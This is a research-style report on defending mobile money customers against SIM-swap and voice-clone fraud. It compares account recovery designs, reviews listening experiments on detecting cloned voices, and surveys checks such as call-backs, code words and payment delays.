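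The best evidence for holding transactions after a SIM swap comes from Mozambique. Kaspersky's *Large-scale SIM swap fraud* (Securelist, about 2019) describes a system there in which mobile operators tell a bank whether a number has had a new SIM within a set period. Most banks then blocked transactions from that number for 48 hours, and some for 72. The country's largest bank had been seeing an average of 17.2 SIM swap frauds a month, and banks that adopted the system had almost none afterwards. Kaspersky published no counts for the later period, but such a large fall, straight after the banks adopted a measure aimed at this fraud, is hard to explain by chance.

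Some of the criminals then changed methods, and Kaspersky saw more hijacking of WhatsApp accounts in Mozambique. Fraudsters use the hijacked accounts to ask the victim's contacts for money. A hold on the victim's own account does not protect those contacts, and a cloned voice would be most useful for deceiving them.

Mobile money operators can apply a hold directly. *MTN Security Practices for Digital Financial Services* (Araduha, 2021), a set of slides from June 2021, lists the rules at MTN Uganda. The company suspended a customer's mobile money account for 24 hours after a SIM swap and required a biometric check for SIM swaps and PIN resets. It allowed one swap a day for each national identity number and none after 8 p.m. The slides give no results.

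A hold on an account after a SIM swap doesn't identify anybody, but it gives the real owner time to notice that their phone has stopped working and to complain. It therefore protects people who use their phones every day better than those who seldom switch them on. Most of the people it affects are honest customers. Safaricom handled about 28,000 SIM swaps a day in 2024 and estimated that roughly 1.5 of them were fraudulent. A 48-hour hold after every swap would leave about 56,000 customers unable to use their money at any moment, and only about three of those accounts would be in a fraudster's hands.

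A milder hold would inconvenience customers much less. The ITU suggests asking for further verification or temporarily restricting high-value payments, particularly if the handset has changed along with the SIM. An average M-PESA transaction is worth about 900 shillings, so a temporary limit of 1,000 shillings a payment would probably let most ordinary payments through. A change of handset is a weaker sign of fraud than it seems, because a customer whose phone was stolen will also have a new SIM in a new phone.

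Operators can also warn the owner. The ITU recommends sending a notice to the existing SIM, if it is still live, and waiting for the owner to agree before replacing it. Vodacom in South Africa uses a weaker version in which, according to MyBroadband, customers have up to two hours to stop a swap they did not request before it goes ahead. Requests made after business hours wait until morning. The ITU's version is safer, but it doesn't work when the phone is lost or stolen, because the owner won't see the notice and a thief could approve the swap.

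Results elsewhere are hard to interpret. ITWeb Africa's *Safaricom launches anti-fraud API for mobile transactions* quotes Nicholas Mulila, then the company's security chief, as saying that SIM swap cases fell from about 200 a month in early 2018 to ten a month by July. The fall came before Safaricom launched its check for banks, so something else caused it. Jitambulishe, which started the previous December, may have helped. Safaricom's estimate for 2024 is equivalent to about 45 fraudulent swaps a month, so either fraud rose again or the company changed how it counted.

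GSMA's *South African Mobile Operators Announce New Services to Combat Fraud* (2024) reported that Cell C, MTN and Telkom had launched SIM swap checks and Number Verification in South Africa. BusinessTech's *Warning to anyone with a smartphone in South Africa* (2026) put the country's annual losses from telecoms fraud at 5.3 billion rand and linked nearly 60 per cent of that to mobile banking fraud driven by SIM swaps. These losses show that launching a check is not enough to end SIM-swap fraud, but not that the checks fail, because nobody seems to have published how many banks use them.

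More operators are adding these checks anyway. The GSMA counts 75 launches of the SIM Swap interface worldwide, ten of them in Africa. The Philippine operator Smart obtained certification for its SIM and handset checks in August, according to PLDT's *Beyond OTPs* (2026). TelecomTV's *Indian mobile operators help online businesses combat scams and identity theft* (2025) reported plans to let banks use the checks of several Indian networks through a single point of access.

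### Recovery in person

Staff at a shop can check a customer against an identity card or match a fingerprint to the one recorded at registration. Both checks work without the SIM or the PIN. A fingerprint can be copied, as a voice can, but the shop controls the reader and staff can see the finger on it, whereas a call centre receives only sound from an unknown device.

Customers can also opt out of SIM replacement by phone. *Mobile money fraud typologies and mitigation strategies*, a GSMA study (Wambugu, 2024), describes an operator whose customers can lock their SIM with a USSD code, after which it can be replaced only at a shop, with identity documents. One interviewee described an impostor who called to request a swap, learned that the customer had locked the SIM months earlier, and gave up. The lock would have worked just as well against a perfect clone of the customer's voice. Techweez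 (2023) reported that Safaricom lets customers limit SIM replacement to the company's own shops, excluding M-PESA agents. Kunchezera (2024) reported that TNM in Malawi launched a feature called SIM swap exemption in 2024 to combat mobile money fraud.

All these options work only if customers set them up beforehand. People who follow security news will do so, but they are probably not the people most at risk. An operator could make the lock the default and let customers opt out at a shop, but then everyone who lost a phone would have to travel to one.

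Wambugu also reports that one interviewee in Tanzania said biometric SIM registration had cut their company's cases of SIM swap and identity fraud by about 90 per cent. INTERPOL reported a 19 per cent fall in attempted mobile money fraud in Tanzania. Both figures can be right, because the first covers two types of fraud at one company and the second covers every type across the country. But the 90 per cent figure is one person's estimate, and no published counts support it.

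Recovery in person depends on honest agents. Club of Mozambique reported that M-Pesa's fraud team in Mozambique had broken up a network of registration agents and fraudulent SIM sellers in Nampula province, and that 28 people had been detained for questioning. Wambugu describes agents who misused a customer's fingerprints to register extra phone numbers in that customer's name. A fingerprint scan can show that the customer was present but not which transaction the customer meant to approve, so it helps to send the customer a confirmation that the agent cannot intercept.

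### Keys on a smartphone

A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the customer's device. The phone creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the service. To log in, the customer unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, a face or a code, and the phone uses the secret number to answer a new challenge from the service.

For example, suppose the phone's secret is 7, and the service holds the public numbers 3 and 33. The service sends the number 4. The phone raises 4 to the power 7, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The service raises 16 to the power 3, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the number it sent. The secret never leaves the phone, and the same answer won't work next time because the service will send a different number. Real keys use far larger numbers, which makes working out the secret impractical.

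The ITU adopted the underlying specifications, from an industry group called FIDO, as international standards in December 2018. In its material on authentication for digital finance, the ITU stresses that biometrics never leave the device and that the method resists phishing. Customers never see the key, so they cannot read it out to a caller as they could a PIN or one-time code. A stolen database of public keys would also be useless to a thief.

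A basic phone cannot hold a passkey, so this design does not work for the customers whose calls it is meant to replace. For a smartphone user who has forgotten the PIN but still has the phone, it would make recovery easier and safer than a call. If the phone is gone, the key may be backed up in the customer's account with Apple, Google or another company, and the security of recovery then depends on how that company verifies its users. Without a backup, the customer has to go to a shop. Nobody appears to have published results from a mobile money operator that uses passkeys.

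In a 2026 trial, the GSMA, TMT ID, the identity company Dock Labs and the Telefónica group's technology arm brought similar technology to the call centre. They gave customers an app that holds proof of their accounts. In the design the GSMA described, staff send the caller's phone the question "Are you currently speaking with our customer support team?" The customer unlocks the app with a fingerprint or face and taps to confirm, and staff receive the result within seconds.

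Biometric Update's *Trusted Caller ID with digital wallet and VCs improves call center authentication* (2026) reported that the method significantly shortened verification in 80 per cent of calls, sometimes from over three minutes to under one. Two-thirds of participants felt it was more secure, and all said they would use it again. The article does not give the number of participants or describe any test against impostors. Savings of two minutes are probably unusual, since the GSMA puts ordinary verification by questions or codes at 30 to 90 seconds. The partners acknowledged that few people have a suitable app and that they had not yet worked out who would pay for it.

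### Voice as one signal among several

An operator could keep speaker verification but never base a decision on it alone. The voice result would raise or lower the operator's confidence in the caller, alongside the SIM check, the date of the last SIM swap and recent account activity. Vodacom Tanzania's SautiPass already combines voice with another step.

A voice match is very strong evidence against an impostor using their own voice, but almost no evidence against one using cloning software. Suppose that 95 per cent of genuine callers match their voiceprints, an invented but plausible figure. At the strict setting in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, an ordinary impostor should match once in 10,000 attempts, so a match would be 9,500 times as likely from the customer as from such an impostor. The clones in the experiment matched between 43.1 and 82.7 per cent of the time, so a match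 would be only 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely from the customer as from a clone.

A failed match is more informative, at least in relative terms, because on the same assumptions clones would fail 3 to 11 times as often as genuine customers. But fraud is so rare that most people who failed would still be honest. If Safaricom had put all 28,000 daily SIM swaps through such a check, about 1,400 genuine customers and at most one fraudster would have failed it each day. A failed match, like an alert from a clone detector, justifies asking for another proof of identity and nothing harsher.

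The other signals can work well without the voice. Wambugu describes a mobile money provider that began scoring the risk of each transaction with machine learning. SIM swap cases fell by 40 to 45 per cent, and the share of attempts it stopped among the types of fraud it targeted rose from about 60 to about 90 per cent. These figures come from the provider, which Wambugu does not name, so outsiders cannot check them.

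The industry has not settled whether to keep using voice authentication. In January 2026 José Carlos Sobreira, who chairs the GSMA's fraud and security group for Africa, presented slides predicting that fingerprint, face and voice authentication would all become more common in mobile money, partly in response to deepfakes (Sobreira (2026), in *GSMA Mobile Money Fraud Management Insights*). The slides summarise a study published in 2024, so the prediction may be older than they are. Also in January 2026, Biometric Update's *Dock Labs webinar pitches decentralized digital ID solution for caller authentication* suggested that AI fakes might soon lead call centres to stop using stored voiceprints.

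### The designs compared

| Design | What it proves | Forgotten PIN, SIM in hand | Lost SIM | Main fraud it leaves open | Whom it shuts out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIN prompt during the call | Caller has the SIM and the PIN | Cannot help, though a reply without a PIN confirms the SIM | Cannot help | Customer deceived into approving | People who cannot read the screen |
| Silent SIM check | Call comes from the registered SIM | Supplies one of two proofs | Cannot help | Stolen or borrowed phone | Anyone calling from another phone |
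| Recent-swap check and hold | SIM has not changed lately | Confirms that the SIM is not new | Delays or limits access to money | Owner does not notice in time | Honest customers with a new SIM, for the length of the hold |
| Shop or agent with document or fingerprint | Person matches the registered customer | Works | Works | Forged documents, dishonest staff | People far away, without papers, or unable to travel |
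| Passkey | Caller has the registered smartphone and can unlock it | Works on a smartphone | Works if the phone or a backup survives | Theft of an unlocked phone, weak backup account | Owners of basic phones |
| Voice as one signal | Speech resembles the voiceprint | Adds some support to the SIM check | Too weak to help much | Good clone together with the other proof | People who never enrolled or whose voice has changed |

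None of these designs protects a customer who is deceived into paying a fraudster. GSMA's *Scam Signal launches in South Africa to tackle APP fraud* describes GSMA members' separate tool for that, which gives banks live phone-network information to combine with payment data, so they can pause a transfer that looks like the result of a scam.

### Customers whom the designs fit badly

A customer who has lost their phone and forgotten their PIN can be identified only by their physical features, what they remember and perhaps an identity card. Operators can reduce the risk by separating requests to freeze an account from requests to reopen it, which callers often make together. A voice match or a few correct answers would be enough for a freeze, because a mistaken or malicious one is a nuisance that the owner can undo. Reopening the account needs strong proof, because a mistake could let a thief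 empty it. A customer could call from a neighbour's phone to freeze the account within minutes, then visit a shop when they can to reopen it.

Checks on the phone protect families less when they share a handset. The silent check confirms the SIM regardless of who is holding the phone, and anyone who can unlock the phone can use its passkey. A PIN prompt can still distinguish between relatives with their own accounts if they keep their PINs secret from each other. A voice check is useful because a brother or wife calling in their own voice would usually fail, although the BBC reporter's twin brother got through at HSBC. If several people use one account, the operator can recover it only for the registered holder, and the others may have money in it that they cannot reclaim.

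There are 11 million active mobile money agents, far more than there are company shops, so fingerprint readers at village kiosks would spare customers a long journey to recover an account in person. They would also put recovery in the hands of a much larger and less supervised workforce. It would be reasonable to let agents reset a PIN when the network recognises the customer's SIM, but to leave SIM replacement to shops, or to let agents do it if larger payments are then put on hold. The ITU also allows somebody else to collect a replacement SIM on a customer's behalf, as long as the operator keeps a facial image of that person. This helps people who are ill or cannot travel, but it could also let a dishonest relative obtain the SIM, which the photograph is meant to deter.

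People who cannot read already depend on others. An interviewee in Pakistan told Wambugu that customers sometimes hand their phones to agents to make transactions for them. A text prompt would increase this dependence, because the customer would need somebody to read it out and might give that person the PIN. Spoken instructions in the customer's language, followed by digits typed on the keypad, avoid this problem and work on any basic phone.

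The same arrangement serves most blind customers. Safaricom's balance line for visually impaired people has worked this way since 2017, and basic phones have physical keys that people can learn by touch. The difficult case is a blind customer who has forgotten the PIN, especially one whose helper is also the person most likely to misuse the account. A voice check lets that customer recover the account without anyone else in the room, which neither a document nor a helper can do.

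### Should voice stay for these customers, with low limits?

One argument for keeping voice recovery is that it could save customers more money than fraudsters steal. Suppose a customer resets a PIN by voice from the registered SIM, and the operator then limits the account to 1,000 shillings a day until the customer next visits a shop. If that takes a week, a fraudster could steal at most 7,000 shillings. If a special trip to the shop would have cost the customer 500 shillings, voice recovery would save more than it lost as long as fewer than one request in 14 was fraudulent. The fare and the limit are invented, but Safaricom's 2024 estimate of fraudulent SIM swaps was one in 18,750, far below one in 14.

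Lighter checks for small balances are also fairer. Stricter checks are hardest on customers who live far away, cannot read or cannot see, and a customer with no other formal account may go without money for food while waiting to travel. Blocking their access to a small balance to prevent an unlikely theft does them more harm than good.

One argument against offering voice recovery to customers who say they cannot travel is that it would raise the share of fraudulent requests above one in 18,750, because fraudsters choose the easiest route and any impostor could make the same claim. Limits on the mobile money account also don't cap the damage in every kind of recovery. Someone who obtains a replacement SIM controls the victim's phone number and can receive bank codes or contact the victim's friends. The most troubling objection is that the people left with the weakest check would be those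 least able to notice a theft, dispute it or survive it.

These objections apply much more strongly to SIM replacement than to PIN resets. When the call has to come from the registered SIM, an impostor with a cloned voice also needs the customer's phone, which leaves mainly thieves and people close to the customer. A defensible compromise would let customers sign up for voice resets in person, so that nobody could claim the exception over the phone, and would cap the daily amount and the number of failed attempts. The operator would bear any loss and would never replace a SIM on the basis of a voice, even if the balance is small. Customers who live with someone they fear should be able to refuse voice recovery.

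### Dishonest staff

Wambugu surveyed people who deal with mobile money fraud in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Judging by the percentages, only about 51 people responded, and roughly half of them worked for mobile money providers. Ninety-four per cent said the fraud they most often encountered involved people both inside and outside the company. At Safaricom, 14 of 33 dismissals in one year were related to SIM swaps, according to Mpasho.

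If an employee can replace a SIM without any proof from the customer, it doesn't matter which kind of proof the rules require. These methods differ in how much they depend on staff. Staff can't skip a PIN prompt or passkey check if the software blocks the request until it receives the correct response. A SIM lock gives the same protection only if call-centre staff can't remove it. In-person recovery depends most on staff, because an employee has to check the document and record what they saw.

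Wambugu recommends having one employee request a change and another approve it. Suppose one employee in 200 would take a bribe. If software assigned the approver at random, the chance that both were corrupt would be one in 40,000. If the first employee could choose the approver, this protection would nearly disappear, because a corrupt employee could pick someone they knew would collude.

Even good controls will miss some of these frauds, and customers often discover them. In the survey, 96 per cent of respondents said they detected fraud through customer complaints, and 55 per cent through automated systems. After a fraudulent SIM swap, however, any alert sent to the customer's number goes to the fraudster's phone. An operator could ask every customer at registration for a second number, such as a relative's, and send a notice there whenever anyone replaces the SIM or resets the PIN. Each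 notice would require only one text message, and staff should not be able to switch the notices off.

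## How can people tell who is calling them?

Login checks do not protect customers when a caller tricks them into sending money, so customers have to judge the caller themselves. In listening experiments, people usually accepted a clone as the person it copied, and they often mistook real voices for fakes. Checks that don't depend on how the caller sounds look more reliable, and most work on a basic phone, but hardly anybody has measured whether they reduce losses.

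### Recognising a familiar voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers of American English. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the two clips in each pair came from the same person. Nobody told the listeners that some voices were artificial, so they listened much as people do when they answer the phone.

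In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger experiment with 1,290 listeners and clones of 100 American public figures. The table shows how often listeners said both clips came from the same person. The figures for Barrington and colleagues are the median rate across listeners, while those for Tang and Groh are the share of all answers.

| Experiment | Two real clips of one person | Real clip and clone of that person | Real clips of two people |
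| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrington and colleagues | 100% | 83% | 11% |
| Tang and Groh | 69% | 59% | 26% |

Both the clones and the real voices did worse in the second experiment. Tang and Groh mostly compared clips from different interviews, whereas the other team's speakers each recorded all their clips for the same project, probably on one microphone. Calls from a relative who rings from a bus one week and from home the next are more like the interview clips.

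These figures roughly measure how well recognising a voice identifies the speaker. Listeners said "same person" about nine times as often for the real speaker as for a similar-sounding stranger in the first experiment, and about 2.7 times as often in the second. In both experiments, they said it only 1.2 times as often for the real speaker as for a clone. The human ear, like speaker verification, therefore offers almost no protection against a clone.

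Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. A mother who has heard her son's voice for decades might do better, but there is little evidence either way. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 102 participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it correctly 37 per cent of the time. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so this figure can't be compared directly with a coin toss. A professor's voice is also much less familiar than a son's.

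Accent may help people tell a relative's real voice from a clone, if they are calm enough to notice the difference. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less like the originals but easier to understand, probably because the cloning software had reduced the accent.

Victims are often not calm. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes how Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing. She followed a caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Gohsen and colleagues found that a simple memory task did not generally make 30 listeners worse at spotting cloned voices of newsreaders, but such a task is far less distressing than believing that criminals have kidnapped your child.

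### Telling a person from a machine

A listener who cannot tell whose voice it is might still notice that it is artificial. *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 529 people listened to English and Mandarin clips and caught 73 per cent of the fakes. The experiment used one speaker in each language and clips of 11 seconds or less.

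People catch about the same share of fake voices as they did in 2021, but they have become more suspicious of real ones. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged English clips, half of them real and the rest from 138 speech generators. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, compared with 72.9 per cent in a similar game in 2021. They accepted only 64.1 per cent of the real voices as real, down from 72.7 per cent. The two games used different recordings, which may explain part of the fall.

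*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) suggests that good fakes make people doubt real voices too. British listeners heard the same 40 real voices mixed with either generic computer voices or clones. They judged the real voices to be human 81 per cent of the time among the generic voices, but only 62 per cent of the time among the clones. They judged the clones to be human 58 per cent of the time. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may also have made the real speakers sound less human.

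People did worst with scam scripts. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard the openings of fake bank, tax and lottery calls, read by two people and two artificial voices that were not clones. They classified only 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly, and many were fairly confident in their wrong answers. With so few voices, a result below 50 per cent probably reflects those four voices more than listeners in general. It does suggest that people find it hard to judge a voice while following a story about their bank account.

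Warning people to be careful may not help much. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) told some of their 47 listeners that a hostile group was targeting users, and told the others that they were testing a promising new technology. The difference in framing had no overall effect on accuracy. Listeners detected fully artificial speech less often than chance would predict, but they had to mark every suspicious stretch of a clip, so a listener who only vaguely sensed that the voice was wrong scored badly.

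Longer and less scripted speech is easier to judge. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, median accuracy was 57 per cent for clips of speakers reading a text and 77 per cent for unscripted answers. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This costs nothing, but nobody seems to have tested it in a live call.

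### What the experiments leave out

Listeners in these experiments heard clean audio files on their own equipment, not over a telephone line. Erscoi and Kinnunen came closest to a real call by adding light background noise. A phone line hides some of a clone's flaws, and listeners can blame the rest on the connection, so accuracy on real calls is probably lower.

The range of languages tested is a larger gap. Almost all the speech was in English, with some in Mandarin, German, Czech, Spanish and Japanese. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025), which tested Spanish and Japanese, found that language and speaking style affected people's judgements, according to Müller and Choong. No detection experiment covered here used an African or South Asian language. Even Bhatti and colleagues, some of whom work in Lahore, used American voices. Listeners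 in the Bangla cloning study rated likeness and had no reason to look for fakes.

Voice clones in less-studied languages may be cruder than those in English, and listeners may have heard fewer of them. Improvements in English voice cloning therefore do not prove that people in Kano or Karachi are equally easy to fool.

### Should call-centre staff trust their ears?

Call-centre staff have no recording for comparison, but they might still try to judge whether a caller sounds human. In the earlier example, 20 of the 2,000 daily recovery calls were clones. If staff judged those calls as well as Müller and Choong's players judged clips, they would catch about 14 clones and wrongly suspect about 710 genuine customers, so roughly one suspicion in 51 would be correct. The players knew that half the clips were fake, so real staff would suspect fewer people but also miss more clones.

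Experts face the same trade-off. Malinka and colleagues gave two practising forensic voice examiners clean recordings in Czech, the language they work in. One accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only four of 16 sentences from fully cloned recordings made with a commercial service. The other caught all 16 clones but called 11 of the 16 genuine sentences fake. Neither was highly certain when wrong, and most call-centre staff could not be expected to be as cautious.

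Training might help a little. Müller and Choong's players improved from 67 per cent accuracy in their first five clips to 71 per cent after 15, though the people who kept playing may have been better from the start. They learned the right answer after every clip, whereas staff almost never find out whether a caller was real. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not make them better at telling which voices were real.

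An operator should tell staff to ignore how a caller sounds and to complete the same checks whether the voice seems convincing or strange. Customers who are ill, have a speech impediment or come from another region are the most likely to sound strange. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, British listeners rated British accents as more real than American ones, and staff in a capital city could easily make the same mistake about a rural accent.

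### Calling back and code words

A customer who gets an urgent request from a relative can hang up and call the number they have saved for that person. The network then connects a new call to whoever holds that number, even if the first caller forged it. The customer should dial from the contact list, not the list of recent calls, which may lead back to the fraudster if the fraudster's number looks like the relative's, as it did in the Indore case.

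Calling the relative back fails if their phone is off, or if a thief has taken over the number through a SIM swap. The thief who answers may also have a clone of the relative's voice. A customer who cannot get through can call someone else who would know, such as a spouse or neighbour.

A code word helps in some of these cases. The family agrees on it in person, and anyone who calls for money has to say it. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher who studies how voices persuade people, recommended this to Arshad. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of identity checks for blind people, describes a participant whose family adopted code words on its own after older people they knew received fake emergency calls in imitated voices.

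Families may forget an agreed code word, or decide in a panic that it does not matter, and they have to change it if someone tells it to a stranger. A personal question can work without any preparation. One respondent to *Easy Come, Easy Go*, a survey of scams in Kenya (Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut, 2025), checked an acquaintance's identity by asking for their home name, a traditional name used within a community. This would stop a distant fraudster but not a neighbour who knows the name.

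### Proving that a company is calling

Customers do not know the operator's staff, so they need a different way to check callers who say they work for it. The simplest is for the operator to call from only one published number. Safaricom does this, and Doğan and colleagues found that many respondents relied on this check. But some scam messages appeared to come from official numbers, because fraudsters can forge the sender.

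In 2024 India set aside numbers beginning with 1600 for service calls from banks and public bodies, and the telecoms regulator later told commercial banks to move to them by January 2026. Customers need to remember only four digits. The scheme depends on banks never calling from ordinary numbers, because each genuine call from one makes customers more likely to accept the next.

Signed caller identification is designed to detect forged numbers. The network where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how confident the network is that the caller may use the number. The receiving network checks the signature and can then label or block the call. Large American networks have had to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their systems since 2021, but older equipment cannot carry the signature. A valid signature also doesn't show that the caller is honest, since a fraudster calling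 from their own number can get one.

A company can confirm a call through its app. The British bank Monzo introduced this in 2023. A customer who gets a call opens the app, which shows whether the bank is on the line. A mobile money operator could offer something similar by USSD, with a menu entry that lists its recent calls to the customer's number. The customer would hang up, dial the short code and check the list. No operator appears to have announced such a service.

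Networks can also play a spoken warning to the customer. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested warnings that people hear during a call and can respond to on the keypad. Blind participants in the pilot asked for the plain wording "This call is likely a scam", in a voice unlike the caller's. The network must first identify the call as suspicious, and it has little evidence for this when a fraudster calls one victim from an ordinary number.

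### Checks in the payment itself

Before M-PESA sends money, a service called Hakikisha ("make sure") shows the recipient's registered name and lets the customer cancel. This exposes a caller who claims to be a cousin but gives a stranger's number. It helps less when the caller's story explains the unfamiliar name, as the friend's surgery did in Indore. It also depends on accurate SIM registration, because a number registered in a false name will show that name.

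If a caller claiming to be a cousin asks for money, delaying the payment gives the customer time to ring the real cousin. But M-PESA handles about 127 million transactions a day, so delaying even 1 per cent would hold up 1.27 million, nearly all of them honest and some for real emergencies. The operator could limit the delay to large payments to new recipients.

The operator could also let the transfer through but delay the withdrawal of cash. South Korea has delayed withdrawals at cash machines since 2012, and recipients of large transfers there now wait 30 minutes. With mobile money, a hospital could see at once that a payment had arrived, but a fraudster could not immediately collect it from an agent. The operator would have to hold onward transfers too.

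Reversing the payment is the last option, and it depends on speed. Customers can ask Safaricom to reverse an accidental payment, but Safaricom can recover the money only if it is still in the recipient's account. Smita, the teacher in Indore, did not learn the truth until the next morning. Easy reversals would also create new frauds, since a dishonest buyer could take the goods and then reclaim the money. For this reason, Safaricom blocks customers from reversing payments to some business accounts. An operator could freeze a disputed sum while it investigates, which protects both sides better than an automatic refund.

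| Check | Works on a basic phone? | Which callers it tests | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling back on a saved number | Yes | Relatives, companies | Number unreachable or taken over |
| Code word or private question | Yes | Relatives | Needs preparation or a good question |
| Single number or reserved prefix | Yes, for people who can read the screen | Companies | Forged numbers |
| Signed caller identification | Partly: the network can block calls, but the phone may not show a label | Any caller with a forged number | Fraudster's own number, older networks |
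| Notice in an app | No, though USSD could replace it | Companies | Customer has to look |
| Spoken warning | Yes | Any caller the network suspects | Calls that raise no suspicion |
| Recipient's name | Yes | Any caller who asks for money | A story that explains the name |
| Delay | Yes | Any caller who asks for money | Customer who still believes the story afterwards |
| Reversal | Yes | Any caller who asks for money | Money already gone |

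### Evidence that these checks reduce losses

There is very little evidence on how well these checks work. Nobody appears to have published losses before and after a mobile money operator introduced any of the checks in the table. The advice to call back or agree on a code word rests on experts' judgement, including that of Mittal and colleagues, who list calling back and asking personal questions as simple precautions. The victims in Indore and California discovered the fraud by speaking to the real relative, but only after they had paid. People who call the relative first and find that the story is false lose nothing, and they rarely appear in news reports.

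In the 2023 Kenyan survey, 73 respondents described 89 scams that had reached them by text or social media. The most common way they spotted scams was by comparing the sender with M-PESA's official number, which they mentioned 32 times. They also mentioned checking their M-PESA balance (11 times), using spam filters and caller-identification apps (10), and verifying who the sender was (9). One respondent almost paid after receiving a text that the account for the rent had changed. They did not have the caretaker's number, so they called the number that had sent the text and found it switched off.

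Nine of the reported scams involved education, and in these the sender often posed as a loved one, such as a child at boarding school who needed money for a calculator. A parent can doubt such a text because anybody could have typed it. A cloned voice would remove that reason for doubt, and checking the official M-PESA number would not help, since the scammer would be posing as a child.

Doğan and colleagues did not measure whether any habit prevented losses. Their respondents were volunteers, mostly younger and better-educated smartphone users, so people with basic phones are largely missing. The survey also covered no scams that began with a phone call.

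An operator could quickly get better evidence by testing a question in its USSD menu. When a customer sends money to a new recipient, the menu would ask whether they have called that person's usual number. The operator would show the question to a random half of customers and compare fraud complaints between the two groups. If one in 10,000 payments to new recipients led to a complaint, the test would need about 3.5 million such payments in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in complaints. M-PESA would reach that number in both groups in little more than a day, even if only one in 20 of its transactions went to a new recipient.
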